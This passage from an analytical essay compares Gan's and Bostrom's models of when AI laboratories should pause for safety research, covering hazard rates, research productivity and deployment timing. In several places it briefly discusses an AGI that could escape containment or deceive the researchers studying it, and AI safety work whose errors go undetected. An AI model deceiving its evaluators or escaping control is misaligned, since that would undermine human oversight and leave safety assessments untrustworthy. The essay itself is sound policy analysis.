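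The productivity of safety research is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project judged that if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this regulation as equivalent to a year's pause at the start, and chose the productivity, m, that would produce the same fall. So the assumption that each month of research reduces the hazard by 8 percent rests on one guess about the regulation's effect and another about which pause it is equivalent to. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, m would be 0.060 instead of 0.086.

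An early pause can be worthwhile even if that figure is badly wrong. At the start of the climb, w is about 0.17 percent of A, so a month's pause is worthwhile even if research is a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. At month 15, w is about 5 percent of A, so the pause is worthwhile only if research is more than half as productive as Gan assumes. A laboratory that doesn't know how well its safety research works therefore has a good reason to pause early, if it is going to pause at all.

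Growing compute is another reason. A laboratory that pauses for a year and then returns to its usual research share has four times as much compute as before, so it gets through the dangerous levels faster. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, while one at month 15 raises it by 7.7. But this assumes that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast the laboratory takes it. If rushing makes the steps more dangerous, the extra compute could make a pause harmful.

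Both papers also assume in their main results that the danger ends at the top of the climb, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. If the danger continues, late research becomes more useful because it also protects against the danger that comes afterwards. For example, Gan examines a rule that makes a laboratory do its research with older models, which mostly delays the end of the climb. The rule lowers the risk by 7 points if the danger ends at the top, but by 30 points if the final model's danger continues and fades only as knowledge grows.

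This still doesn't make every late pause worthwhile. A one-month pause at month 17, with the usual safety share, would be worthwhile only if the cumulative hazard after the climb exceeded about 1.46, which is more than the hazard of the entire climb.

### Bostrom's case for pausing later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that safety research will probably progress fastest once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can only study earlier systems and guess which results will carry over. Afterwards, they can run the actual system under restrictions, probe it, modify it and use it to help with the research.

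Bostrom therefore assumes that progress is very rapid for the first weeks or months, then fast for about a year. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow because the easy improvements have run out. For many inputs, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it.

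The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would cure most diseases and ageing, so a long delay would deprive many people of much longer lives. In the simplest version, safety progress is steady and the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent a year and 1.7 years at 90 percent a year. If safety work achieves nothing, the best choice is to launch at once. Someone who also cared about future generations could accept much longer delays.

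Bostrom and Gan differ most over how dangerous it is to wait once a very capable model exists. In Bostrom's main calculation, an undeployed AGI adds no danger, so waiting exposes people only to the ordinary death rate of about 0.2 percent a month. A more pessimistic version doubles that rate. In Gan's scenario, holding the final model for a month would carry about a 45 percent chance of catastrophe, even with the safety knowledge that a full-speed laboratory has by then.

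The danger of a late pause depends on whether a laboratory can study a dangerous AI model without letting it escape or do damage. Gan's h(F) describes an AI model in use, but a laboratory that pauses could withdraw its best one from customers and most of its own staff. Gan's model doesn't include this option, so it probably overstates the danger of a careful late pause. Bostrom's main calculation understates the danger, because studying an AGI means running it, and an AGI capable enough to be very useful to researchers may also be capable enough to deceive them.

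A burst of progress could justify a late pause even if Gan's hazards are right. A one-month pause at month 17, with all the freed compute going to safety, is worthwhile if research is about 1.5 times as productive as Gan assumes. The burst that Bostrom imagines might easily exceed that. But Bostrom assumed these phases without estimating them from data. A laboratory that counted on them would have little time to recover if they didn't arrive.

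Gan's models leave out the political drawbacks of an early pause. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to accept another when it matters. A long pause could also push AI development towards less careful developers or the military. These are good reasons not to stop the whole industry too soon, but they don't apply to moving some compute from customers to safety, because that doesn't delay any models. The approach in Gan's second paper would therefore let a laboratory do early research while keeping the option of a later pause.

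### Whether better models do better safety research

The case for waiting depends on stronger AI making safety research much more productive. According to Gan, Amodei argues that today's models have already made it far more productive than it was a few years ago. This is plausible, since the models can write code for experiments and are better subjects for study than earlier ones. Gan calls the claim a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator could rely on. The gain is also as much a reason to do research now as to do it later. Only further gains are a reason to wait, and we can't tell from the past few years how large those will be.

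Safety research may also benefit less than capability research, because its results can be harder to check. A laboratory can test whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but it is much harder to test whether a method would stop a model from deceiving people in a situation nobody can yet create.

AI help is easiest to trust when people can check it with little effort, for example by running code the AI wrote for an experiment. It is harder to trust when the AI decides which experiments to run or whether the results show that a model is safe. Better models could therefore greatly speed up some parts of safety research while the slowest parts limit overall progress.

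Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast over the climb. If safety research got only half that speed-up, it would still become five times as productive, more than the threefold increase in the table of start dates. But if people could check the AI's safety work no faster than before, the productivity of safety research might hardly rise while capabilities improved, and a laboratory that waited for better tools would be making a serious mistake.

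Undetected errors would also make it hard for a laboratory to know how much protection it has. Suppose it pauses for a year at the start of the climb, relies on AI for the research, and believes it has removed 89 percent of the later hazard. If mistakes in the AI's work meant it produced only half the expected knowledge, the research has removed 67 percent, and the remaining hazard is about three times what the laboratory thinks. The laboratory might then resume development too early. Learning to detect such errors is therefore valuable early work, because any laboratory that leaves most of its safety research to later models will depend on it.
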